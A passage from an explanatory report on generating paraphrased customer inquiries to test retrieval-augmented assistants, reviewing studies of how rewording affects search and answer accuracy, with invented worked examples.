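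The crowdworkers' checks of meaning, described in the previous section, covered only some of the results. Queries by the six personas kept their meaning more reliably, in 92% to 100% of pairs. The figure was 92% for Noah, a child persona, but 67% for the child group, whose description also asked for misspellings. The samples were small, but the gap suggests that a team should test the wording of each profile as well as choose which users to include.

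The crowdworkers then judged whether each variant fitted its profile. For a persona, they chose between the correct one, another picked at random and "equally likely". For a user group, the alternative was the opposite group, such as native speakers instead of non-native speakers. A variant passed if both annotators chose either the correct profile or "equally likely", so two people choosing at random would have passed 44% of the variants. Pass rates ranged from 55% for the persona Priya to 100% for voice users. The rate for non-native speakers was 62%, and the queries attributed to them were no easier to read than those attributed to native speakers, contrary to what the researchers expected.

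These checks measure how closely the variants match the annotators' idea of a child or a voice user. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the variants with queries from real children or voice users. A shop that has messages from non-native customers would do better to read them before writing the profile.

To see whether the profiles affected search, the team ran the variants through 15 systems, including keyword search, embedding search and rerankers. They scored the results with *NDCG@10*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when highly relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Here are the scores of one seed and some of its variants on BM25 and on ANCE, an embedding search system.

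| Query | Profile | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | None (seed) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | Emily the scientist | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | Noah the curious child | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick | Non-native speaker | 0.07 | 0.13 |
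| What to do when antibiotics make you queasy | Paraphrasing | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Emily's version ruined the word search and improved the embedding search. Across all the seeds, the child and misspelling profiles produced the lowest scores on every system. In the 2022 set, the non-native speaker and novice profiles also scored significantly below the seeds, while the expert, senior and mobile user profiles scored above them. In the 2021 set, most systems did best on the seeds. The researchers suspect this is because the competition's organisers had added passages relevant to those queries to the collection. A shop could create a similar bias by writing help articles around inquiries that it later uses as seeds.

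The order of the systems changed less than their scores. Alaofi and colleagues compared the rankings under different profiles with *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ values ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. A τ of 0.74, for instance, means about 13% of the 105 pairs swapped places. Nearly all the swaps involved systems whose scores didn't differ significantly, and no two profiles gave significant results in opposite directions. However, the top-ranked system sometimes changed.

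Grading the variants required new labels, because human judges had never seen 41% to 48% of the passages in the top ten. The researchers used GPT-4o to produce them. When they showed it the seed query, its judgments favoured results found with the seed's wording, so they gave it a short description of what the searcher needed instead. Any team that grades paraphrases with a model can do the same. The generation method suits customer inquiries, since it starts from existing wordings. The scores are less likely to carry over, because the seeds were short web queries and the systems only searched and did not write answers.

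### Rewriting in the style of real inquiries

A team that has customer messages can put some in the prompt as style examples instead of describing a user. The prompt then contains the seed, the facts to keep and perhaps five messages from other customers. The database company Chroma has used real examples similarly, but to generate questions from documents. A sample question paired with its paraphrase can also show how much to change. The rewriting prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of assistants that help the public with legal problems, has fields for such a pair, the type of variation and the tone.

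From real examples, the model can pick up habits that nobody thinks to describe, such as leaving out greetings or pasting in a tracking message. But it may also copy their content, so that a neighbour mentioned in one example turns up in the paraphrase. Copying is easier to spot when the examples come from unrelated requests, and changing the selection for every seed stops the same five customers from setting the style of the whole test. The team has to anonymise the examples as well as the seed.

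### Generators that control the mix

The methods described so far don't specify how many paraphrases of each kind a test should contain. DataMorgana, a tool that Filice and colleagues built, generates questions from documents and lets the team set the proportion of each kind.

The team first defines several sets of categories and gives each category a probability. The default configuration has five sets:

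- the question asks for a short fact or for an open-ended answer;
- it goes straight to the point or starts with something about the user;
- it is a short or long natural question, or a short or long search query;
- it uses the document's wording or avoids it;
- the user is an expert or a novice.

For each question, the tool picks a random document, draws one category from each set, and puts the descriptions in a prompt. A model then writes a question and its answer. The default sets allow 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. The tool draws each category independently, so if half the users are novices and a quarter of the questions are short search queries, about an eighth of the questions will be short search queries by novices. To have novices use search queries more often than experts, the team has to combine the two properties into one set.

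Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with three other generators, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Vanilla" repeated a single prompt for every document. Know Your RAG used fixed question types, and DeepEval made its questions evolve by set rules. One of the four document collections belonged to a government chatbot for citizens, which is fairly close to a customer assistant. The results there were:

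| Generator | Questions with a four-word sequence found in another question | Grammatical repetition | Similarity of meaning | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 98.2% | 10.7 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Know Your RAG | 83.3% | 7.3 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| DeepEval | 86.5% | 7.7 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| DataMorgana | 67.0% | 6.6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In the first three columns, lower figures mean more variety. To measure grammatical repetition, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech and calculated how much a compression program could shrink the file. Similarity of meaning is the average similarity between the questions' embeddings. A model scored answerability from 0 to 1, based on whether the source document answered the question.

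DataMorgana produced the most varied questions on these measures, though two thirds of them still shared a four-word sequence with another question. It also scored lower on answerability than the single repeated prompt, which allowed any question that suited the document. DeepEval's questions had a wider vocabulary on some collections, apparently because they were wordy and full of technical terms. The comparison measured variety and quality, but not how closely the questions resembled what citizens asked the chatbot.

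The sampling procedure also works for seeded paraphrases, but the diversity figures don't apply to them, because many of the differences come from the choice of document. A shop could replace the document with a seed and draw a tone, a length and a type of user for each paraphrase. It should leave out the categories that change the request, such as whether the answer is a fact or open-ended, and be careful with the category that adds information about the user.

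### Separating the request from its wording

Li, Liu and Gao (2024), in *GRAMMAR*, go further and define each request before wording it. A model uses the structure of a company database to write query templates in the database language SQL, each with a blank for a name or other value. A model then follows a separate prompt to turn each template into several sentences with the same blank. A program fills in the blanks from the database and runs the SQL query to get the answer. For example, one query for a company's address becomes both "What is the address of 'Carlton Innovation Precinct'?" and "Where is 'Carlton Innovation Precinct' located?"

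The resulting questions are closest to need-derived ones, and their answers come from the database rather than a model. For a fictional engineering firm, a 49-row database yielded 157 requests, each worded six ways, for a total of 942 questions.

Grouping the questions by request helps to explain failures. If the assistant gets every wording wrong, Li and colleagues call the request a *gap*, since the information may be missing or the request may be beyond the assistant. If it gets some wordings right and others wrong, the wording must matter. They measure this sensitivity by leaving out the gaps:

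$$R=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all questions}-\text{questions in gap groups}}$$

Suppose a shop tests ten requests with six wordings each. The assistant answers every wording of two requests incorrectly and gets 42 of the other 48 questions right. Its accuracy is 42/60, or 70%, but *R* is 42/48, or 87.5%. Of the 18 errors, 12 come from two requests that may need new help articles, not from unusual wording. Grouping the questions by request can also help find the faulty component. If a wrong answer used the same documents as a correct answer to the same request, the search probably worked and the language model made the mistake.

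Seeded paraphrases suit this analysis because the paraphrases of each seed already form a group. But six similar paraphrases can all fail because of wording they share, and the problem then looks like a gap. Using SQL also limits which requests can be included, because a query can return the status of an order but not the right response to a customer who wants an exception to the returns policy.

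### Temperature, instructions and multiple models

Every method that uses a language model depends on the model's settings. The model chooses each token according to a list of probabilities, and the *sampling temperature* controls how even those probabilities are. A token with probability *p* at the standard temperature of 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*.

Suppose a model can begin a paraphrase in three ways, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 91%, 7% and 2%. In twelve attempts, the model would use the most likely opening about eleven times at 0.5, eight times at 1 and seven times at 1.5. A higher temperature brings out rarer wordings that already have some probability, but it also makes unlikely facts and mistakes more common. Alaofi and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 produced repetitive word sequences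 and much less variation, and they chose 1 after people did a first check of the results.

Telling a model to be diverse changes the probabilities of its outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that prompting reliably increased the measured variety of responses. It doesn't remove every repeated pattern, as the stock openings in the rewrites by Cao and colleagues show. Asking for several versions in one response can help because the earlier versions are part of the model's input when it writes the next one. A variation called *verbalized sampling* also asks the model to give each version a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a program then draws from the list.

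Asking the model for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list, on simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities with probabilities and 92.4% without, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without. Listing answers is a different task from rewording an inquiry, but the plain list is easier to set up and seems a reasonable place to start.

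Using several models adds a wider range of writing habits, though perhaps not as wide as a team would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar responses, sometimes with long identical passages. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained even with a stricter baseline. Paraphrases of one inquiry have to resemble each other, so they are best compared with several customers' messages about the same problem.

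Using a different model to write the paraphrases can change the conclusions. Cao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama 3.1 70B in place of GPT-4o-mini. On one question set and search model, GPT-4o-mini's informal rewrites had lowered search scores by 13.7% and its polite ones by 10.7%. With Llama, the informal rewrites lowered them by 9.7% and the polite ones by 14.0%. The Llama test used only 500 questions, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a shop that used only one model might blame informality for a problem caused by how that model writes informal text.

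### Twelve variants of the parcel inquiry

The imaginary shop makes test items from a parcel inquiry in its files, which reads "My parcel says delivered but I never got it. Order 48213. Thanks, Tom Bell". The team removes the name and order number, which the answer doesn't need, and saves the rest as seed 017. It also notes that the message arrived on a Thursday, one day after the carrier's scan. The team labels the seed with the article on packages that show as delivered, an answer that includes the 48-hour wait, and the expected action, which is to give that answer.

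The team makes two variants with a typing-error script and one by round-trip translation. For the other nine, it uses this prompt three times, at a temperature of 1:

> A customer of an online shop sent the message below. Write three messages that other customers with the same problem might send. Keep these facts: tracking shows the parcel as delivered, and the customer does not have it. Do not add dates, products or steps already taken, and do not ask for anything new. Begin each message differently. Write in the following style:

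The style is "more polite" in one run and "a customer using voice input" in another. In the last, the team pastes in five anonymised messages from other customers. The invented results are:

| No. | Variant | Method | Generator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My parcle says delivered but I never got it | Typing errors | Script | keep |
| 2 | My parcel says delivered but I neve got it | Typing errors | Script | keep |
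| 3 | My package says it was delivered but I never received it | Round trip | Translation model | keep |
| 4 | Could you help me, please? My parcel is marked as delivered, but I haven't received it. | More polite | Model A | keep |
| 5 | Could you please help? My parcel is marked as delivered but I have not received it. | More polite | Model A | duplicate |
| 6 | I'm sorry to bother you, but tracking shows a delivery and I have no parcel. | More polite | Model A | keep |
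| 7 | Hi, the tracking says you've delivered my parcel but I haven't got it | Voice user | Model B | keep |
| 8 | My parcel never came, can you tell me where it is | Voice user | Model B | reject |
| 9 | So it's saying my parcel was delivered and it really wasn't | Voice user | Model B | keep |
| 10 | says delivered, no parcel | Real examples | Model B | keep |
| 11 | parcel was delivered monday apparently, asked next door and nothing | Real examples | Model B | reject |
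| 12 | order marked as delivered but havent had it | Real examples | Model B | keep |

To find duplicates, the team ignores capitals and punctuation and calculates the Jaccard index for every pair of variants. Variants 4 and 5 contain 18 different words between them and share 14, which gives an index of 0.78. This is above the team's limit of 0.7, so the team drops variant 5. It doesn't compare the variants with the seed, because that would remove the ones with typing errors, which are meant to be near copies of the seed.

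Next, a person who knows the policy checks the other eleven against the label, with help from the filters described in the previous section. Number 8 fails because it leaves out the tracking status, so it could come from a customer whose parcel is merely late. Number 11 fails because it adds facts. A parcel delivered on Monday is past the 48-hour wait by Thursday, so the correct action is to send the customer to customer service. In it, the customer has also already asked next door, a detail the model copied from one of the five style examples despite the instruction. The team could keep number 11 as a separate test item with a new label, but not as a paraphrase of seed 017.

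That leaves nine paraphrases. The team records where each one came from. For number 7, the record lists seed 017, voice user, model B, temperature 1 and the prompt version. If the assistant later fails mostly on paraphrases by model B, the team can read them and decide whether the assistant has a weakness or the model writes oddly. If the shop shortens the waiting period to 24 hours, it can use the seed number to find and relabel all nine at once.

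## How much rewording changes the assistant's answers

Once the shop has valid paraphrases of its seeds, it can run the assistant on them and compare the answers. A single accuracy figure for the whole test doesn't show whether the assistant fails on a few requests however they are worded, or fails on some wordings of every request.

### Three measures

Suppose the shop tests three assistants on four requests, each with four paraphrases. In this invented table, ✓ marks a correct answer and ✗ marks a wrong one. When an assistant gets several paraphrases of a request wrong, it gives the same wrong answer each time.

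| Request | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel shown as delivered | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| Return of worn boots | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| New address for today's order | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| Card charged twice | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All-wordings accuracy | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Agreement | 100% | 50% | 100% |

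*Average accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct. *All-wordings accuracy* is the share of requests that the assistant answers correctly under every paraphrase. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to paraphrase *j* of request *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With *n* requests and *m* paraphrases of each,

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_{ij}\qquad\qquad\text{all-wordings}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m}c_{ij}$$

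*Agreement* is the share of pairs of answers to the same request that give the customer the same information, whether or not it is correct. Four answers make six pairs. Assistant B gives three matching answers and one different answer to each request, so three of the six pairs match and its agreement is 50%.

Assistants A and B have the same average accuracy, but their all-wordings accuracy differs by 75 points. The shop may be able to fix A with one better article about double charges, whereas B could fail a customer with any of the four requests. Assistant C gives the same answer to every wording of a request but is wrong about three out of four requests, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of quality.

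All-wordings accuracy also depends on the number of paraphrases per request. If an assistant had an independent 95% chance of answering each paraphrase correctly, it would get all four right for 81% of requests, but all 20 right for only 36%. Two all-wordings scores are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number.

Some of the variation in an assistant's answers occurs even when the wording stays the same. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency on identical inputs as separate from robustness to rewording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found only modest consistency between repeated runs, even at a temperature of zero where supported. A shop can measure this variation by running each unchanged seed as many times as it has paraphrases. If the assistant gets all four runs right for 81% of the seeds and all four paraphrases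 right for 78%, rewording lowers the score by only about three percentage points.

Researchers often report ratios instead. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and cap the result at 1. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of assistants in Southeast Asian languages, divides the rate at which three runs of a task all succeed by the average success rate. The same calculation, with paraphrases in place of runs, gives 1 for assistants A and C and 0 for B. Since A and C get the same ratio, it has to be reported with the average.

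### Falls in search and answer quality

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of the rewrites described in the previous section. The original questions came from four public sets. Natural Questions and MS MARCO contain real search queries, while PopQA and EntityQuestions contain simple factual questions. They ran the originals and the rewrites through two embedding search models, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, then gave the top five passages to nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

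Recall@5 here seems to work like Hit@5, counting any passage that contains the answer as a correct source. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The table shows relative drops averaged over the four question sets, and the last column also averages over the nine language models.

| Rewriting | Change in length (tokens) | Fall in Recall@5, both search models | Fall in Recall@5, ModernBERT | Fall in correct answers, ModernBERT |
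|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | −0.3 | 19.6% | 20.1% | 27.6% |
| Typing errors | 0.0 | 18.5% | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Less formal | +13.7 | 16.7% | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Less readable | +5.2 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| More polite | +7.3 | 6.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |

The largest relative fall in Recall@5 was 40.41%, for informal rewrites of MS MARCO questions with Contriever. Recall@5 was already low, so this was a drop of about ten points, from 25% to 15%. Typing errors in Natural Questions caused a smaller relative fall with the same model, 31%, but a larger drop in points, 19, from 62% to 43%. For a shop, the drop in points is usually more useful because it shows how many more customers would be affected.

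Small differences between the rows may not mean much, because the rewrites started from different original questions. Contriever found the answer for 59% of the original PopQA questions in the typing-error test, but for 70% of those in the informality test.

The measured drop also depends on how answers are graded. Across all the experiments, the share of answers that contained the reference answer fell by 16.5%, while the share that matched it exactly fell by 41.2%. Polite rewrites of Natural Questions lowered exact matches by 44.6% but the share containing the answer by only 4.7%. Cao and colleagues think polite questions sometimes prompt wordier replies, which fail an exact match even when they are correct.

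Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the answers of one large model, Qwen2.5-72B. On MS MARCO, Qwen's accuracy on informal rewrites fell by 20.7% when its answers were checked for the reference text, but by only 4.1% when GPT-5-mini graded them. On PopQA, the two falls were similar (10.7% and 11.8%). The PopQA falls therefore look real, while much of the MS MARCO fall in answer accuracy may come from the grading method.

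### How a search failure reaches the answer

Suppose search finds the right article for a share *h* of questions. The language model answers a share *a* of those questions correctly, and a share *b* of the questions for which search missed the article. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=h\,a+(1-h)\,b$$

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly when search finds the right article (*a*) and 20% when it doesn't (*b*). If rewording lowers the share of questions for which search finds the article (*h*) from 80% to 65%, accuracy falls from 76% to 65.5%. That is a relative fall of 14%, compared with 19% for search, because the model still answers some questions correctly without the article.

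On public trivia, *b* can be fairly high because the model learned many of the facts in training. It is unlikely to have learned that this shop asks customers to wait 48 hours, so *b* should be lower for the shop's assistant, and almost every search failure should lead to a failed answer. *b* should be higher for advice that most shops give, such as checking with the neighbours.

After round-trip translation, correct answers fell by a larger percentage than search performance on all four question sets. This could not happen if rewording affected only search, so the garbled questions probably also made it harder for the language models to use the passages they received. With typing errors, correct answers fell by a smaller percentage than search performance on three of the four sets, perhaps because the models could usually read past a misspelling once they had the right passage.

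Cao and colleagues also tested the language models without search. On PopQA, rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 22.53% with search and 10.78% without it. Each percentage is relative to accuracy on the original questions, so the models could still be more accurate with search after rewording. For example, if accuracy on the original questions were 60% with search and 30% without, it would fall to 46% and 27%.

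Rewording often moves the right passage down the list without removing it. Typing errors lowered Contriever's recall by 22.2% for the top five passages but by 12.0% for the top 100. A reranker can recover some of these passages. In the PopQA tests, adding one raised Recall@5 by 16.6% for rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals. Using a larger language model helped less reliably. Going from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen family cut the loss of PopQA answers on hard-to-read rewrites from 22.4% to 16.3%, but the loss from round-trip translation stayed at about a third.

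### Which component is sensitive to which change

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested search and the language model both separately and together. They used GPT-4o to make public benchmark questions more formal, make them ambiguous, or pad them with related but unnecessary information. A script added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. They compared four search systems and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

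The table shows Recall@5 for the embedding model BGE and for BM25. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, and its documents are medical research articles.

| Version of the question | Natural Questions, BGE | Natural Questions, BM25 | BioASQ, BGE | BioASQ, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Padded | 55.1% | 23.6% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| More formal | 61.7% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 37.9% |
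| Ambiguous | 51.6% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 50.0% | 25.9% | 30.4% | 35.9% |
| Errors in 25% of words | 34.4% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 29.9% |

Padding hurt BM25 much more than BGE, because each extra word can raise the wrong article's score. On BioASQ, BM25 was nine points ahead of BGE on the original questions and eight points behind on the padded ones. Perçin and colleagues also conclude that keyword search handles typing errors better, but their figures are mixed. With errors in 10% of the words, BM25 lost fewer points than BGE on Natural Questions but more on BioASQ.

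To test the language models separately from search, the researchers gave them only the correct documents. The models mostly recovered from errors in 10% of a question's words. Ambiguous questions still lowered accuracy, and padding the questions lowered it sharply on BioASQ.

The study also measured whether changes in the final answers followed changes in search or changes in the documents-provided test. For BGE with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, they followed search more closely, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.40, compared with 0.15 or less for the documents-provided test. On BioASQ, typing errors again acted mainly through search, but padding and ambiguity acted mainly through the language model (0.35 and 0.33, compared with 0.05 and 0.15 for search). All of these correlations are fairly weak, so neither search nor the language model explains most individual failures.

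The performance drops on questions reworded to be ambiguous probably overstate the effect of valid paraphrases. The prompt asked GPT-4o to make each question "unclear to answer", and one suggested change was to replace "rapper" with "artist". A customer question made that vague may need a new label.

A shop can test its own paraphrases by giving the assistant the relevant article along with each one. If the assistant has the article on missing parcels and still wrongly promises a refund to a customer who writes "so when do I get my money back?", better search won't fix the problem.

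### Newer embedding models

The search models in the experiments above are older than many now in use. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models built from large language models, again with reworded public questions, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They measured relative falls in NDCG@10, the ranking score from the previous section.

On MS MARCO, misspelling one word per question lowered Contriever's score by about 42%. The scores of three newer general-purpose models, Qwen3, Linq and GTE, fell by only 6% to 12%, while those of two newer models that specialise in questions requiring reasoning fell by about 27%.

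Replacing one word with a synonym lowered MS MARCO scores by 22% to 27%, with little difference between old and new models. However, many of the replacements were probably bad. One of the two methods used the first synonym listed in WordNet, as did the script whose outputs Penha and colleagues had found valid less than 40% of the time. A published example changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A model that does poorly on this query may still work well when a customer writes "parcel" instead of "package".

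Question length also seems to matter. Whole-sentence paraphrases lowered scores by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO, where questions average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6. A longer question leaves more unchanged words for the search to use. If the same applies to customer messages, one odd word should hurt the search less in a detailed complaint than in a short message like "says delivered, no parcel". The two question sets differ in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

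Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, tested embeddings on a task other than search. They measured how well the similarity between two embedded sentences matched human ratings, before and after a model paraphrased the sentences. Over six sets of paraphrases, the five models' average scores fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 84.9 to 79.9, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version fell slightly less, from 81.4 to 77.2. The human ratings were for the original sentences, so any change of meaning in the paraphrases would also have lowered the scores.

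### Assistants that rewrite the query or search repeatedly

Rewriting each message before searching can improve retrieval for some wordings and worsen it for others. Cao and colleagues tested one such method, *HyDE*, in which a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question and the system searches for real passages like it. With ModernBERT on PopQA, HyDE raised recall by an average of 2.6% for four kinds of reworded question, but lowered it by 11% for round-trip translations and by 5.4% for the original questions. If translation has damaged a name, the imaginary passage will probably be about the wrong person.

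Some assistants also decide whether to search, and can search several times before they answer. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*. DRAGIN searches when the model's next-word probabilities suggest uncertainty. With Search-o1, the model writes search queries as part of its reasoning.

The researchers took 500 questions from each of six public sets and made six synthetic variants of each: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled and ungrammatical. Twelve volunteers, all researchers in language technology or related fields, also wrote two rewrites for each of 100 questions per set. These are the results for Search-o1 with the language model QwQ-32B and BM25 search, as average accuracy over three runs:

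| Question set | Original | Informal | Misspelled | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 38.2% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 72.8% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Natural Questions | 53.5% | 49.9% | 59.6% | 41.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 57.5% |
| HotpotQA | 60.2% | 55.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| MuSiQue | 33.8% | 28.4% | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Misspelling and human rewriting lowered accuracy on nearly every set. The exception was Natural Questions, where the misspelled versions scored higher than the originals, but this is hard to interpret because the score on the originals had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs. Turning a question into a command usually made less difference, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA the commands scored slightly above the originals.

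Rewording also changed whether the model decided to search. Human rewrites reversed that decision in up to 55% of cases with QwQ-32B. On SQuAD, the reversal rate stayed between 43% and 45% at every temperature from 0 to 1, so random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. A shop can avoid this problem by having its assistant search for every question about its policies.

Repeated searching can make an early change in wording more harmful. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier. For both the original question and a human rewrite, the assistant first searched for each film's director, in almost the same words. By the fourth search, it was looking up a director's year of birth for the original, but for the rewrite it was searching for a "korean movie director" and no longer found any of the relevant documents. Rewording also changed the number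 of searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with Search-o1 and QwQ-32B, the number differed from that for the original question by about 80% on average, which would make the assistant's cost and response time harder to predict.

The human rewrites were shorter than the synthetic variants, so the loss of accuracy didn't come from padding. But some may have changed the request, because the instructions allowed writers to drop or add information as long as the original answer still fitted. The published validity check covered only the synthetic variants, and the two researchers who did it passed 96% and 98% of a sample. The writers had also seen the original question and its answer, unlike a customer asking for the first time.

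The experiments above used fairly small language models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service tasks from *τ-bench*. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially between models, and the newest generally showed modest improvements. Airline customer service is closer to a shop's customer service than trivia questions are, but the airline test had only 26 tasks, so each one accounted for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

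### From benchmark questions to customers

These studies all reworded existing questions or instructions, as a shop does when it makes seeded paraphrases. They show that rewording can lower search and answer quality even when the correct answer stays the same, as it did in about 95% of the rewrites that Cao and colleagues checked by hand. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to the shop's paraphrases than the finding itself.

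The measured effect depends partly on the error rate researchers choose, and Cao and colleagues chose 20% per word. In tests by Perçin and colleagues, errors in 10% of the words lowered BGE's recall on Natural Questions by 23%, and errors in 25% lowered it by 47%. A shop that doesn't know its customers' error rate can't tell which figure is closer to its own case.

Style and length are also hard to separate, because the informal rewrites were about 14 tokens longer than the originals. Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the falls, since round-trip translation lowered scores without making the questions longer. That shows that other changes can do harm, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. In the padding test by Perçin and colleagues, extra information lowered recall in all four search systems. A shop could separate the two effects by varying tone and length independently.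 Suppose it gets these invented scores:

| Tone | Same length as the seed | 14 tokens longer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 74% |
| Informal | 79% | 72% |

The long informal versions score eight points lower than the seeds. The full table shows that the extra words account for six or seven of those points and the informal tone for only one or two. Comparing only the seeds with the long informal versions would therefore overstate the effect of informality.

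Using public questions may also exaggerate how far scores fall after rewording. Frank and Afli point out that models may have seen benchmark items in training, which raises their scores on the original wording. Some of the fall would then come from losing that advantage. Models are less likely to have seen a shop's private customer messages, but these also differ from benchmark questions in length and subject, so the shop's results could be better or worse.

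Even with an accurate measure of sensitivity, the shop can't calculate an overall score until it knows how common each kind of wording is. Suppose search finds the right article for 80% of cleanly typed messages, and typing errors lower this by 18.5%, to about 65%. The overall rate is then 79.3% if 5% of customers make that many errors, and 74.1% if 40% do. The experiments estimate the 18.5% drop, but none of them measured how many customers make that many errors.

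## Whether synthetic wording represents what customers write

The shop can use its test scores as a forecast only if the test questions resemble the inquiries customers will send. The two sets can differ in the mix of requests, the spread of wordings for each request, and the share of inquiries that the help articles don't answer. Paraphrasing can widen only the spread of wordings. The other two depend on which seed inquiries the team starts from.

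Suppose the shop takes a random sample of 200 customer emails as seeds and paraphrases each one 20 times. The 4,000 paraphrases contain only requests found in the seeds. If one email in a thousand is about a parcel left with a neighbour who has since moved away, the sample has an 82% chance of missing that request (0.999²⁰⁰). Making 40,000 paraphrases from the same seeds wouldn't change that. For a request that accounts for 1% of emails, the chance of missing it is 13%.

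The team can also distort the mix while preparing the seeds. Suppose 60 of the 200 emails are about missing parcels, and the team deletes near-duplicates until only 10 remain. Missing parcels then make up 10 of 150 seeds, so they account for 7% of the seeds and paraphrases instead of 30%. The team can restore the original proportions by weighting the results, but only if it recorded how many emails each seed stood for.

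Labelling tends to remove inquiries whose answers aren't in any help article. For example, "Where is my order right now?" needs a lookup in the order system. A team that wants a source label for every seed will discard this one, so its test will contain only questions answerable from the articles, however many paraphrases it makes. The team could instead keep the seed and give it an action label, such as looking up the order or handing over to a human.

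### How differently people word the same need

The best-known measurements of human wording come from web search. In *UQV100* (2016), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues collected 10,835 queries, about 108 per need, from 263 crowdworkers who had read descriptions of 100 information needs. After the researchers corrected spelling and merged identical queries, 5,764 remained, or about 58 per need.

In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person planning a summer hike, who might type "what hiking options are there in summer in sangre de cristo" or "sangre de Cristo, new mexico hiking". They counted between 19 and 101 distinct queries per information need in *UQV100*.

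Penha and colleagues labelled queries from this collection and found that people in the same situation often ask for different things, so not all of these would be valid paraphrases of each other. Paraphrases of one seed vary only the wording, so the shop needs several seeds for the same situation.

Wording also varies with the person. In *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six of the *UQV100* descriptions to 64 people in a laboratory. The group included eight people for each combination of age (18 to 42, or 50 and over), gender, and whether they spoke only English or other languages too. Participants saw each description as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and wrote their first query outside the search engine, so autocomplete couldn't supply any words.

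Age had the most consistent effect on the 384 queries. Older participants wrote longer queries with more punctuation and more words that weren't in the description. Some younger participants explained that Google usually guesses what they need. Men wrote longer queries than women, and multilingual participants were more likely to phrase a query as a question. The task also had a strong effect, and participants wrote longer queries for complex tasks than for simple ones. These results come from many separate significance tests on a small group of people who each wrote six queries, so the weaker results, including most of the language effects, could be due to chance.

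None of the three characteristics had a significant effect on how easy the queries were to read. In the user-profile study by Alaofi and colleagues, the queries GPT-4 wrote as a non-native speaker were also no easier to read than those it wrote as a native speaker, which may be realistic, at least for non-native speakers with good English. Abu Onq and colleagues excluded people who weren't proficient in English, so their study doesn't cover customers who struggle with the language.

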